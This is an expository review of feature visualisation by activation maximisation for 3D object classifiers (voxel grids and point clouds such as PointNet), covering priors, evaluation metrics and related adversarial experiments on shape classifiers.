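# Feature visualisation by optimisation for 3D object classifiers

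## What a class-optimal shape is, and what the networks take as input

Feature visualisation by optimisation, also called activation maximisation (AM), is a way of finding out what a trained neural network responds to. A researcher freezes the network's weights, picks one neuron, and adjusts the input until that neuron responds as strongly as possible. The technique developed in research on image classifiers, where the result is a picture. A 3D object classifier takes in a shape and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "chair", "airplane" or "bathtub". Applying AM to the "chair" score produces the class-optimal shape for "chair", which is the shape the classifier rates highest as a chair, or at least the highest-rated one the search could reach.

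The class-optimal shape for "chair" may look nothing like a chair. Most work on the subject tries to steer the search towards recognisable objects, and each technique added to do this makes it harder to tell how much of the final shape comes from the classifier.

### Activation maximisation

Write $a_i(x)$ for the activation of neuron $i$ when the network receives the input $x$. With the weights fixed, AM looks for

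$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, a_i(x),$$

the input at which the activation peaks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method with one extra condition, that $x$ have a fixed length. Some such bound is often necessary. If an activation grows in proportion to its input, as it does in a network's first layer, anyone can drive it as high as they like by scaling the input up, and there is no maximum to find.

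Nobody can solve the equation directly for a deep network, so the search proceeds by gradient ascent. It starts from some $x_0$: random noise, zeros, or the average of a dataset. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, then gives the derivative of $a_i$ with respect to every number in the input. Training uses derivatives to change the weights; AM uses them to change the input:

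$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a_i(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size. When the input is a set of points in space, the derivative amounts to one arrow per point. Suppose a point sits at (0.20, 0.50, 0.10), its arrow is (10, −4, 0) and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The point moves to (0.30, 0.46, 0.10). All the other points move along their own arrows in the same step, the network scores the new shape, and the loop runs again until the activation stops rising or the budget of steps runs out. Tan (2022), in *Visualizing Global Explanations of Point Cloud DNNs*, allowed 20,000 steps.

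Gradient ascent climbs towards a local maximum, so different starts can produce different shapes, and a shape called "class-optimal" may not be the global maximum. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per neuron and were surprised to find that most led to roughly the same pattern. But their networks were small and their inputs were handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs, so the result is weak evidence that the same would happen with a modern 3D classifier.

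### Which neuron to maximise

Any neuron will do as a target. A hidden neuron, somewhere in the middle of the network, has no label, and whoever looks at the result has to work out what it depicts. The output layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, so its labels are known in advance. The raw score there is the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

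One can maximise the logit $a_c$, the probability $p_c$, or the logarithm of the probability (log-softmax), which are different objectives. If a three-class classifier gives a shape logits of 2 for "chair", 1 for "stool" and 1 for "table", the probability of "chair" is 0.58. Raising the chair logit to 5 increases this probability to 0.96, but so does lowering the other two logits to −2. In the second case, the probability rises only because the classifier scores the shape lower as a stool and as a table, while its chair score stays the same.

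For this reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised logits, and they report that the probabilities gave visually poorer images when they tried them. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, repeat the argument for current image networks. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), also found that logits gave better pictures but were less sure of the reason: softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. The derivative makes that plausible:

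$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial a_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x} \right).$$

The factor $p_c$ is close to zero when the starting shape is far from the class, so the input barely changes at each step. Taking the logarithm removes this factor and leaves only the bracketed term. If a random starting shape has a chair probability of 0.001, the first step is a thousand times larger with log-softmax than with softmax.

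There is still a case for optimising probabilities rather than logits. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" logit is likely to excite the "impala" neuron too, perhaps even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Optimising softmax or log-softmax penalises that overlap, so the result contains features specific to the class. The same problem arises with desks and tables in 3D classifiers. Tan (2024), in *DAM*, maximises log-softmax and reports that it clearly improved the shapes. DAM also uses a separately trained model of realistic objects, which is consistent with a remark in *Feature Visualization* that probabilities become a sensible target once such a model constrains the search. Two papers that each present "the chair" may therefore have optimised different things,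 either the chair score alone or how well the classifier distinguishes the shape from every other class.

### How the image work came to rely on priors

Erhan and colleagues had applied AM to hidden neurons in networks trained without labels. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the output neurons of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They subtracted a penalty on large pixel values, $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, from the score and obtained images with recognisable fragments of the class. A year later Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, maximised the softmax output instead, continuing until the network was 99.99% confident. The images were mostly unrecognisable. The paper's leading explanation is that a classifier only learns where to draw boundaries between classes. In a space with many dimensions,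 the region on the "lion" side of the boundary can be vastly larger than the small part that lion photographs occupy, and nothing in gradient ascent keeps the image in that small part.

The remedy was a prior, meaning any constraint or source of data, other than the classifier's score, that steers the result towards realistic objects. The simplest prior is a penalty $R(x)$, so that the search maximises $a_i(x) - R(x)$. The penalty can apply to differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Yosinski and colleagues, in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), combined several such methods and got clearer images than earlier attempts. A generative prior is much stronger. It uses a separate network $G$, trained to turn a short code $h$ into a realistic image. The search then runs over codes, maximising $a_i(G(h))$,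 and can return only images that $G$ can produce. Nguyen and colleagues credit this approach with greatly improving image quality. *Feature Visualization* notes, however, that one may no longer know which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the generator.

### Global explanations and attributions

AM is used to study a class, while attribution methods start from one particular input and score each part of it by how much it contributed to the output. In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of a photograph and watched how the classifier's output changed. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of the class score at a given photograph and took its size at each pixel as that pixel's importance. Their method computes this derivative once, at a real input, and displays it, whereas AM uses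 the same derivative over thousands of steps to move the input away from its starting point.

For a 3D classifier, an attribution might colour the points of one scanned chair by importance. A class-optimal shape is meant as a global explanation of what the model has learned about chairs in general, though Tan concedes that such an explanation need not be accurate for every classification. Searching the dataset for the real chair with the highest score takes less computation and is guaranteed to return something that looks like a chair. But that chair has legs, a seat and a back whether or not the classifier uses all of them. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem with images: if a neuron fires at a photograph of a bird on a branch, we cannot tell from the photograph alone whether it responded to the bird or the branch. Optimisation can in principle separate the two, because adding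 a branch does not improve the result unless it raises the activation. A prior learned only from images of birds on branches weakens that advantage.

### Voxels, points, meshes and views

A solid object has several obvious numerical forms, whereas a photograph has one, a grid of pixels. The choice of form determines what an optimiser can change.

A voxel grid divides space into small cubes and records which are filled. Convolutional networks work on it almost unchanged, with 3D filters instead of 2D ones. Resolution is limited, however, because the number of cells grows quickly as the grid gets finer. VoxNet, an early network of this type, uses a grid of 32 × 32 × 32, or 32,768 cells, and doubling the resolution along each side multiplies the number of cells by eight. Activation maximisation (AM) on a voxel grid changes how full each cell is.

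A point cloud is a list of coordinates, usually sampled from the object's surface. It commonly has 1,024 points, so the input is 3,072 numbers. AM can move these points but cannot add a surface between them, because the format has no surfaces. A mesh joins its points (vertices) into flat faces, and designers' CAD models are normally meshes. Multi-view methods render the object from many directions and pass the pictures to an ordinary image network, so a gradient reaches the shape only if the renderer is differentiable.

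Accuracy does not determine which of these formats to use. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) reports an average class accuracy of 90.1% for a multi-view network with 80 renderings per object, 86.2% for its own point cloud network and 83.0% for VoxNet. None of the three needs colour or surface texture. An image classifier can recognise a leopard by its spots, but a classifier given only coordinates must rely on geometry, so its class-optimal shapes can contain only geometry.

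### PointNet

PointNet is the network that most of the point cloud studies try to explain. Its design follows from the fact that the points of a cloud have no particular order, so listing them differently does not change the object. For 1,024 points, the number of possible orders has more than 2,600 digits. A network that treated the first point in the list differently from the second would have to learn that all these orders describe the same object. Qi and colleagues tried an ordinary network of that kind, and it reached 24.2% accuracy. Sorting the points first raised this to 45.0%, and a recurrent network, which reads the points one after another, reached 78.5%.

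Their own solution builds the indifference to order into the arithmetic. The classification network works as follows.

1. A small alignment sub-network looks at the whole cloud and outputs a 3 × 3 matrix. Multiplying every point by this matrix turns (and possibly stretches) the object towards a standard pose.
2. The same small network then processes every point separately, with the same weights each time. Its layers have 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 neurons, so each point ends up with 1,024 features. Partway through, a second alignment sub-network multiplies the 64 features that each point has by then by a 64 × 64 matrix.
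3. Max-pooling takes, for each of the 1,024 features, the largest value that any point has achieved. The cloud is now a single list of 1,024 numbers, however many points went in.
4. Fully connected layers, of 512 and 256 neurons, turn that list into one logit per class.

The network computes $\gamma(\max_i h(x_i))$, where $h$ is the network applied to each point and $\gamma$ is the layers after pooling. Since $h$ is the same for every point and a maximum doesn't depend on order, the order of the points doesn't affect the output. For example, if three points have the features (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), max-pooling returns (0.7, 0.9) in any order. Removing the third point wouldn't change the result, because it supplies neither maximum. The points that do supply a maximum are called the cloud's critical points. Averaging doesn't depend on order either, but it was less accurate in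 the tests, at 83.8% against 87.1% for max-pooling. Adding the two alignment sub-networks raised the accuracy with max-pooling to 89.2%.

Most later networks also use information about each point's neighbours, which PointNet's per-point stage lacks. PointNet++ applies small PointNets to local clusters of points, and then to clusters of clusters. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features from the links. At every layer, it redraws the links to connect points with similar features. PointMLP groups neighbouring points, rescales each group, and passes it through plain per-point layers with shortcut connections. *Flow AM* (2024) observes that nearly all point cloud models still compute features for points, pool them, and then work with global features of the object.

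### The datasets and the two distances

Nearly all the training data comes from two collections of computer-made models. ModelNet40 has 12,311 CAD models in 40 classes of man-made objects, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. ShapeNet's classification set has 45,969 models in 55 classes, with 35,708 for training. The models lack the gaps and noise of real laser scans. For PointNet, Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each model, scaled the point cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1, and rotated it by a random angle about the vertical axis during training. A classifier trained this way is unlikely to favour chairs that face a particular direction, but its training data includes very few chairs lying on their side.

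To judge how readily a person would recognise an optimised shape (its perceptibility) without asking people, the point cloud papers measure how close it comes to real objects. The Chamfer distance (CD) compares points directly. In the form that Tan uses, for a generated cloud $x_g$ and a real one $x_r$,

$$CD(x_g, x_r) = \frac{1}{|x_g|} \sum_{p \in x_g} \min_{q \in x_r} \lVert p - q \rVert_2 .$$

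The one-way Chamfer distance (CD) is the average distance from each generated point to the nearest real point. Suppose the real object is a crude stool with two seat points, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and two feet, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the generated cloud has only two points, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1.2). The first generated point lies exactly on the real seat and the second is 0.2 away from it, so the CD is 0.1, an excellent score even though the legs are missing. The more usual version of the measure adds the average distance from each real point to the nearest generated one, which here is 0.6, mostly because of the missing legs. The one-way version doesn't penalise missing parts, which matters when measuring whether the shape of a whole object has emerged.

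The Fréchet distance (FID) compares features instead of positions. One passes a set of real shapes and a set of generated shapes through a reference network, records the activations of a late layer, and summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (how the features vary, singly and together):

$$FID = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

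With a single feature, this distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 2.0 and standard deviation 1.0 for the real shapes, and mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.6 for the generated ones, the distance is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Lower is better for both measures.

For images, FID uses a standard photograph classifier as its reference network. That classifier is no use for 3D shapes, so Tan uses the layers after max-pooling in a PointNet. PointNet is also the main classifier he wants to explain, so the reference network has the same architecture as the network being studied. Tan generates ten shapes per class and compares them with five real ones drawn at random. Five objects can vary in at most four independent directions, while these layers have hundreds of features, so if FID is computed class by class, its covariance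 term is estimated from very little data.

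## Voxel networks: class samples and gradient steps on a grid

A voxel grid is the 3D format most like a photograph, so activation maximisation (AM) should transfer to voxel classifiers with little change. However, early research mostly used other methods to examine these networks. When researchers did take gradient steps on a grid, they started from real objects and tried to fool the classifier.

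### Drawing a sample for a class

In *3D ShapeNets*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) presented the ModelNet collection and what they believed to be the first deep learning model for 3D shapes. The model is a deep belief network, which learns how probable each combination of inputs is, whereas an ordinary classifier only learns to assign labels. Its inputs are a category label $y$ and a grid $x$ of 30 × 30 × 30 cells, each 1 inside the object and 0 outside. The network learns the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ from 100 CAD models in each of 40 categories, with each model rotated to 12 positions.

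Each convolutional layer has hidden units $h$ that are either on or off, and it assigns an energy to every combination of grid $v$ and hidden units:

$$E(v,h) = -\sum_f \sum_j \left( h_j^f (W^f * v)_j + c^f h_j^f \right) - \sum_l b_l v_l ,$$

where $W^f$ is a filter and $b$ and $c$ are biases. Combinations with low energy are probable. A unit lowers the energy by switching on where its filter matches the grid, and it switches on at random: if the match and the bias add up to 2, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. Above three such layers sit a fully connected layer of 1,200 units and a top layer of 4,000 units, which connects the features to the label. There is no pooling, because pooling would make it less certain which cells to fill when the network rebuilds a shape.

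The network produces shapes by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws some variables at random while holding others fixed. To complete a partial scan, Wu and colleagues fill the unseen cells at random, pass the grid up through the network to draw a label, and pass the signal back down to draw new voxels. They then restore the observed cells and repeat the process; fifty rounds are enough. Sampling a class such as "chair" would instead mean fixing the label and leaving every cell free. The paper shows the resulting shapes for several categories but doesn't write out this variant. The slides of UT Austin's *CS354 Lecture 27* also give Gibbs sampling as the model's generation process.

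A chair drawn this way differs from a class-optimal chair for two reasons. Bayes' rule gives the first:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(y).$$

Activation maximisation (AM) on a classifier's log-softmax raises only $\log p(y \mid x)$, the confidence that a given grid is a chair. The sampler also depends on $p(x)$, the probability of the grid itself, which acts as a built-in prior. Suppose the classifier gives an ordinary chair a chair probability of 0.95 and a scatter of cells 0.9999. AM scores the scatter higher, but if the scatter is a million times less probable as a grid, the sampler draws the ordinary chair about 950,000 times as often.

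The second reason is that samples show the typical range of a class, whereas AM searches for an extreme, even when both use the same distribution. Suppose a model fills each of 100 cells independently with probability 0.6. The most probable grid has all 100 cells filled, but its probability is about 6 × 10⁻²³, and nearly every sample will have between 45 and 75 filled cells.

The samples also come from a different network than the one used for classification. For the recognition tests, Zhirong Wu and colleagues replaced the top layer with class labels, trained the network further, and fed its features to a separate linear classifier, which reached 77.3% accuracy on 40 categories. The chairs sampled from the original model are evidence of what it had learned about the data, but they don't show which features the final classifier used to separate chairs from stools.

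### Searching the training data

To visualise each hidden neuron, the same researchers took the 100 training examples that produced its highest responses, cropped them to the region that the neuron receives input from, and averaged them. The averages showed surfaces and corners in the first layer, parts of objects in the second and third, and whole objects from the fourth layer up.

In *Learning a Probabilistic Latent Space of Object Shapes via 3D Generative-Adversarial Modeling*, a different group, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), used a similar search on 3D-GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns 200 random numbers into a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these generated objects from real ones. For neurons in the discriminator's second-to-last convolutional layer, the researchers displayed the five training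 objects that activated each neuron most strongly. They then coloured the parts responsible using guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back to the input.

The five objects for a given neuron had very similar overall shapes, and the coloured parts were consistent across them. Jiajun Wu and colleagues concluded that the neurons are selective for overall shape and have also learned something about object parts. The discriminator was trained without category labels, yet a linear classifier using its features reached 83.3% on ModelNet40, about the same as VoxNet, which was trained with labels.

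The consistency of the parts is better evidence than the similarity of the objects, because similar objects, like the photograph of the bird on a branch, don't show which part activates the neuron. Colouring narrows this down, but only among the parts that the five objects have. The paper doesn't report deleting a coloured part and measuring the activation again, which would have been a direct test. The discriminator only classifies objects as real or generated, so it has no "chair" neuron whose most activating shape one could look for.

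### Following the gradient on voxels, points and views

Su, Gadelha and colleagues (2018), in *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers*, took the gradient with respect to the input for all three main formats. They wanted to know how easily one can fool each kind of classifier. Starting from a real shape $s$, they chose a wrong class $y'$ and moved the shape so as to raise the score $\phi$ of that class:

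$$s' = s + \alpha \nabla_s \phi(s, y').$$

This is the same update as in AM, but it starts from a real object and is applied only once. Since one step did not always change the classifier's prediction, the reported numbers come from running up to 1,000 steps. After every step, the procedure clips the shape so that no value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. Su and colleagues searched between 0.001 and 0.9 for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the wrong class scored highest.

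The experiment used the first five test objects from each of ModelNet40's 40 classes. Each object had two target classes, the ones that scored lowest in two of the networks, giving 400 deliberately hard attempts per classifier. The voxel classifier was a deeper version of VoxNet, and the point classifier was PointNet. The view-based classifier was VoxMVCNN, a hybrid built for the experiment that renders a voxel grid from six directions with a differentiable renderer and passes the pictures to an image network. It was tested with and without earlier training on ImageNet photographs.

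| Classifier in the test by Su and colleagues | What the gradient changes | Successes out of 400 | Smallest $\epsilon$ (mean ± spread) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | point coordinates | 379 | 0.045 ± 0.054 | 86.8% |
| VoxNet | cell occupancy | 370 | 0.061 ± 0.057 | 85.6% |
| VoxMVCNN, no ImageNet training | cell occupancy | 290 | 0.041 ± 0.027 | 84.4% |
| VoxMVCNN, with ImageNet training | cell occupancy | 399 | 0.006 ± 0.006 | 88.2% |

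For the ImageNet-trained hybrid, the altered shapes were almost impossible to tell from the originals. To make the changes visible in the supplement, the researchers plotted the cube root of the occupancy, which raises 0.006 to 0.18. Following the gradient towards "cup" slightly altered some other object, which was enough to change the label but did not make the object look anything like a cup.

Su and colleagues' numbers do not establish their conclusion that PointNet is more robust than the other two. An $\epsilon$ of 0.045 is a shift in position and one of 0.061 is a change in how full a cell is, and they warn against comparing them. The attack also succeeded slightly more often on PointNet than on VoxNet. The comparison between the two hybrids is fairer, since they have the same input and the same renderer, and there ImageNet training cut the mean $\epsilon$ from 0.041 to 0.006. This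 understates how much harder it was to fool the hybrid without ImageNet training, because the mean leaves out the 110 attacks on it that failed. The input format therefore cannot by itself explain how a classifier's gradient behaves.

The failures at $\epsilon = 0.9$ probably occurred because 1,000 steps of gradient ascent were too few or the search got stuck. At this setting, an empty cell can become 90% full and a full one 90% empty, so the permitted changes can produce a slightly blurred version of any object in the target class. VoxNet would very probably classify many of those correctly. The step size may have contributed, since the paper gives $\alpha$ as 10⁻⁶. At that rate, a cell can move by 0.061 in 1,000 steps only if its derivative averages about 61, so either the scores were extremely steep or the real steps were larger.

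The experiment matters for AM because it shows that the first gradient steps can make "cup" a classifier's highest-scoring class long before the shape has a rim or a handle. But the procedure looked for the smallest change that would work, so it tells us little about the shape that would result from continuing to raise the score. If the optimisation started from an empty or random grid and ran for 20,000 steps, the small changes might add up to recognisable parts or to noise.

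### Cells that are neither full nor empty

Voxels in the training data are 0 or 1, but gradient steps can give a voxel any value. Su and colleagues clipped their cells to the range from 0 to 1 and drew each voxel at a size that matched its occupancy. This makes the result possible to draw, although a cell of 0.06 still couldn't exist in a solid object.

In most of the successful attacks on VoxNet, rounding the grid at 0.5 would return every cell to its original value, and the classifier would give its original answer again. For example, an empty cell at 0.061 goes back to 0, and a full cell at 0.939 goes back to 1. This holds for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. These examples therefore show how the network behaves between valid grids, where it had no training data.

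Changes this small can matter because the grid has so many cells. For example, a score could add up all 27,000 cells, half with weight +1 and half with weight −1. Each cell's value can move only one way, up if the cell is empty and down if it is full, so about half the cells can change in the direction that raises the score. Changing each of these by 0.006 raises the score by 13,500 × 0.006 = 81, as much as switching 81 of them completely between empty and full.

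The renderer in VoxMVCNN can add to the effect. It computes the brightness of a pixel from the cells $V$ along the line of sight as

$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\sum_k V_k\right).$$

A line through 30 empty cells gives a brightness of 0. If each cell rises to 0.006, the sum is 0.18 and the brightness is 0.16, so values too small to notice in the grid produce a noticeable grey in the picture. This can't be the whole reason the ImageNet-trained hybrid was so easy to fool, since the other hybrid used the same renderer.

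Subtracting a penalty such as $\lambda \sum_k V_k(1-V_k)$, which is zero only when every cell is full or empty, pushes an optimised grid towards 0 and 1. So does passing an unrestricted number through a steep sigmoid to get each occupancy. Rounding at the end is simpler, but the rounded shape may score much lower than the one the search found. The derivative at an empty cell gives the effect of filling it very slightly, and in a nonlinear network, filling it completely can have a different or even opposite effect. The 3D ShapeNets sampler avoids this problem by drawing every cell as 0 or 1 from the start. A generative prior does not always avoid it, since 3D-GAN's generator ends in a sigmoid and also returns fractions.

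### Activation maximisation on volumes

Very few people seem to have run AM on the class score of a voxel object classifier, and none of the voxel studies above did. The necessary components were available by 2016, though. VoxNet could supply the score, and 3D-GAN's generator could have served as the kind of generative prior that image researchers were using.

Despite its title, *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, by Schönhof, Werner and colleagues (2021), uses four attribution methods rather than feature visualisation by optimisation. Its networks rate CAD models of manufactured parts on how easily a machine can grip, orient and separate them. The paper describes DeepDream, an image technique that repeatedly adds a scaled gradient to a picture, but does not apply it to the parts. It also notes that the plain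 gradient marks the voxels that would make an object more or less like the target class, which does not explain why the object belongs to that class.

In medicine, Sagar (2020) applied AM to 3D networks trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease in MRI brain scans. The master's thesis, *Learning Shape Features and Abstractions in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, used AM to compare the filters the networks had learned and showed how different layers encoded patterns. It maximised the response of filters inside the networks, not the score for the diseased class. The six initial designs classified only 62% to 77% of 129 test scans correctly, while always answering "healthy" would have scored 55%. Scans suit AM better than objects do in one respect, because grey-scale voxels can legitimately take values between 0 and 1. Sagar also trained networks on scans reduced to zeros and ones, for which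 fractional values are again a problem.

The thesis also includes a small object classifier, trained on bottles, lamps and vases from ModelNet, which reached 98% accuracy. Sagar examined it with attribution, which highlighted seemingly arbitrary parts of the objects and left it unclear what drove the decisions. Generating the shape that maximised the "vase" score would have been a natural next step, but the thesis reports AM only for the brain scans.

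More recent work still relies on attribution. In *ArchShapeNet*, Yin, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a voxel network to distinguish 2,000 building forms by architects from 2,000 generated by a design plug-in, and report an accuracy of 94.3%. They explain the network's decisions with maps of the gradient at each voxel, which is strongest at edges, corners and abrupt changes of surface and weakest on flat or regular areas. From this they infer that the network recognises human work by its irregularity and detail, and they advise makers of such plug-ins to add more of both. The maps only show where the score is sensitive. AM could test whether irregularity raises the "architect" score by starting from a plain block, maximising that score and checking whether the block becomes more irregular.

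## Point clouds without a prior: why plain gradient ascent gives scattered points

Without a prior, activation maximisation (AM) on the class score of a point cloud classifier does not produce recognisable objects. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, describe their attempt on PointNet as "fruitless". A handful of points moved far from the rest, and the cloud did not look like any object. Much of this effect follows from PointNet's max-pooling layer, and a calculation with four points can reproduce it.

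### Critical points and the upper-bound shape

Only a cloud's critical points, which supply the maxima in PointNet's max-pooling layer, contribute to the pooled features. Qi and colleagues proved a theorem about how freely the other points can change. For every cloud $S$ there are two sets of points, the critical set $C_S$ and the upper-bound shape $N_S$, such that

$$f(T) = f(S) \quad \text{whenever} \quad C_S \subseteq T \subseteq N_S .$$

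A cloud $T$ that contains all the critical points of $S$, and nothing outside the upper-bound shape, gets the same output as $S$. To draw the upper-bound shape, Qi and colleagues passed points from all over a cube with sides of length 2 through the network. They kept every point whose features are all less than or equal to the corresponding pooled features of $S$, since adding such a point cannot change any maximum.

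In Qi and colleagues' pictures, the critical points trace a rough skeleton of the object. This fits the finding in *3D Point Cloud Feature Explanations Using Gradient-Based Methods* (Gupta, Watson and Yin, 2020) that attributions were high at edges and corners and low on flat surfaces. The skeleton also explains why PointNet tolerates missing points. When Qi and colleagues deleted half the input points, PointNet's accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points and VoxNet's by 40.3.

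There can be at most as many critical points as pooled features. With 1,024 points and 1,024 features, every point could be critical, but some points supply the maximum value for many features, and many of the others matter little. Tan and Kotthaus estimated how much each point matters with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one. On average, 397 of the 1,024 points contributed positively to the prediction, and just one or two points made up the top fifth of the attribution.

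PointNet's two alignment sub-networks each have their own max-pooling layer, so a point can also affect the score by supplying the maximum value of a feature there. If it supplies no maximum in any of the three max-pooling layers, the derivative of the score with respect to its coordinates is exactly zero, and gradient ascent does not move it.

### One step by hand

Suppose four points lie in a plane and the score is $2\max(x) + \max(y)$. The two features are the coordinates, and the layers after pooling give the first twice the weight of the second. The largest $x$ is 0.9 and the largest $y$ is 0.8, so the score starts at 2.6. One gradient ascent step of size 0.1 has the following effect.

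| Point | Start | Derivative of the score | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| B | (0.9, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.1, 0) |
| C | (0.1, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| D | (0.3, 0.3) | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.3) |

The score rises to 2 × 1.1 + 0.9 = 3.1. Only B and C, the critical points, have moved, and B is now outside the range from −1 to 1 that ModelNet40 objects occupy. After nine more steps, B is at (2.9, 0), C is at (0.1, 1.8) and the score is 7.6, but A and D have not moved. At the beginning, the upper-bound shape was the region where $x \le 0.9$ and $y \le 0.8$. Moving A and D anywhere in that region, or adding a thousand more points to it, would not have changed the score, so the score does not determine where most of the points should go.

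PointNet's real features are more varied than the two coordinates in the example. When Qi and colleagues plotted 15 of them, each responded to points in a different region of space. Far from the origin, however, they behave much like those coordinates. The layers that process each point only multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero, so along any straight line outwards a feature eventually rises or falls at a constant rate, or stays level. If it rises, and the later layers give it positive weight, moving the point further out keeps increasing the score. That point is also likely to exceed other points' values on other features, which leaves even fewer points with a gradient.

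Clipping the coordinates to the legal range would stop B at $x = 1$, but A and D still wouldn't move. Replacing max-pooling with averaging gives every point a gradient, but with the score $2\,\mathrm{mean}(x) + \mathrm{mean}(y)$ it is the same for all of them. Each of the four points has the derivative (0.5, 0.25), so the whole cloud moves without changing shape. For a shape to emerge, most points must have a nonzero gradient, and the gradients must differ from place to place.

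### The experiment on PointNet, and the attack that came out of it

Tan and Kotthaus ran 1,000 steps of AM on PointNet from three starts: all points at zero, an average of the test objects, and a real car. In each case, a few points moved outwards, and integrated gradients assigned almost all the positive attribution to them. The researchers also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the points shared the movement. It is 0 if every point has moved equally far and 0.999 (1 − 1/1,024) if only one of 1,024 points has moved. It climbed to about 1 within a few steps.

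This failure gave them the idea for an attack. They picked the point with the highest attribution, froze the other 1,023, and moved that point to lower the score of the class the network had predicted. The attack changed PointNet's prediction for 98.7% of the test objects. They then replaced the max-pooling layer and repeated the attack.

| Pooling in PointNet | Accuracy | Success of the one-point attack | Gini coefficient of the attributions |
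|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1% | 98.7% | 0.91 |
| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% | 0.53 |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% | 0.49 |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% | 0.57 |

This is the best experimental evidence that max-pooling causes the concentration on a few points. It is indirect evidence about AM, because Tan and Kotthaus changed the pooling only for the attack. Running AM on the average-pooling version would have been a more direct test. If the points still scattered, max-pooling could not be the whole explanation.

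Using information about neighbouring points does not prevent the problem. The one-point attack also worked on 99.1% of objects for PointNet++ and 90.9% for DGCNN. On PointNet++, the point ended up an average of about 16 units away from the original object, which fits inside a sphere of radius 1.

Such distances are possible only because coordinates have no upper limit, whereas a pixel can't be brighter than white. Tan and Kotthaus tested the effect of removing this limit by attacking single pixels in a network trained on images of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded on 1.2% of the images when the pixel had to stay between black and white, and on 51.7% when it could take any value. The digit network is too different from PointNet for a precise comparison, but the missing limit clearly accounts for part of the weakness.

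### Four places to start

Most points stay where they are, so the starting cloud largely determines what the result looks like. Tan tried four starting clouds in his later study of PointNet on ModelNet40 (preprint 2022, published at the computer vision conference WACV in 2023). He measured the results with the one-way Chamfer distance (CD) and the Fréchet distance (FID). Lower is better for both.

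| Start | CD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| All points at zero | 0.266 | 0.119 |
| Random points | 0.245 | 0.016 |
| Average of the class | 0.230 | 0.097 |
| One real object | 0.085 | 0.071 |

The zero and random starts activated the target neuron strongly, but Tan saw only individual points moving outwards. If a zero start puts all the points in exactly the same place, they tie for every feature, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which of them moves.

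The random start's FID of 0.016 is as good as that of the autoencoder method Tan proposes instead, yet he reports that people can hardly recognise anything in its clouds. To see why, he computed the FID of random points spread more and more widely. It fell steeply as the points spread. Once they filled a cube reaching about 0.2 from the centre in each direction, FID no longer separated them from real objects, although CD still did. Tan concludes that FID partly measures how spread out the points are, so he combines it with CD in a composite score. Max-pooling probably contributes to the problem too, because the reference network is itself a PointNet, in which a point has no effect unless it supplies the maximum value of some feature. The 0.016 may be little more than the score of the initial noise.

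Tan takes the idea of starting from a class average from image research, citing *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016). It makes sense for images because a given pixel is always in the same place, so an average over similar photographs keeps a blurred outline. In a point cloud, the 500th point may be on the leg of one chair and the back of another. ModelNet40 has about 62 test objects per class, and averaging 62 unrelated positions shrinks their spread by a factor of about eight. This leaves a small ball of points near the centre, hardly different from the zero start, and its CD is only slightly better.

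The real object gives by far the best CD, and Tan says that it outlines the objects best, but that the contours come from the starting object, not the optimisation. A chair with a few points moved is still a chair, so 0.085 is probably close to the distance between one untouched chair and a few others. His table doesn't give the CD of the starting objects, which would confirm or refute this estimate.

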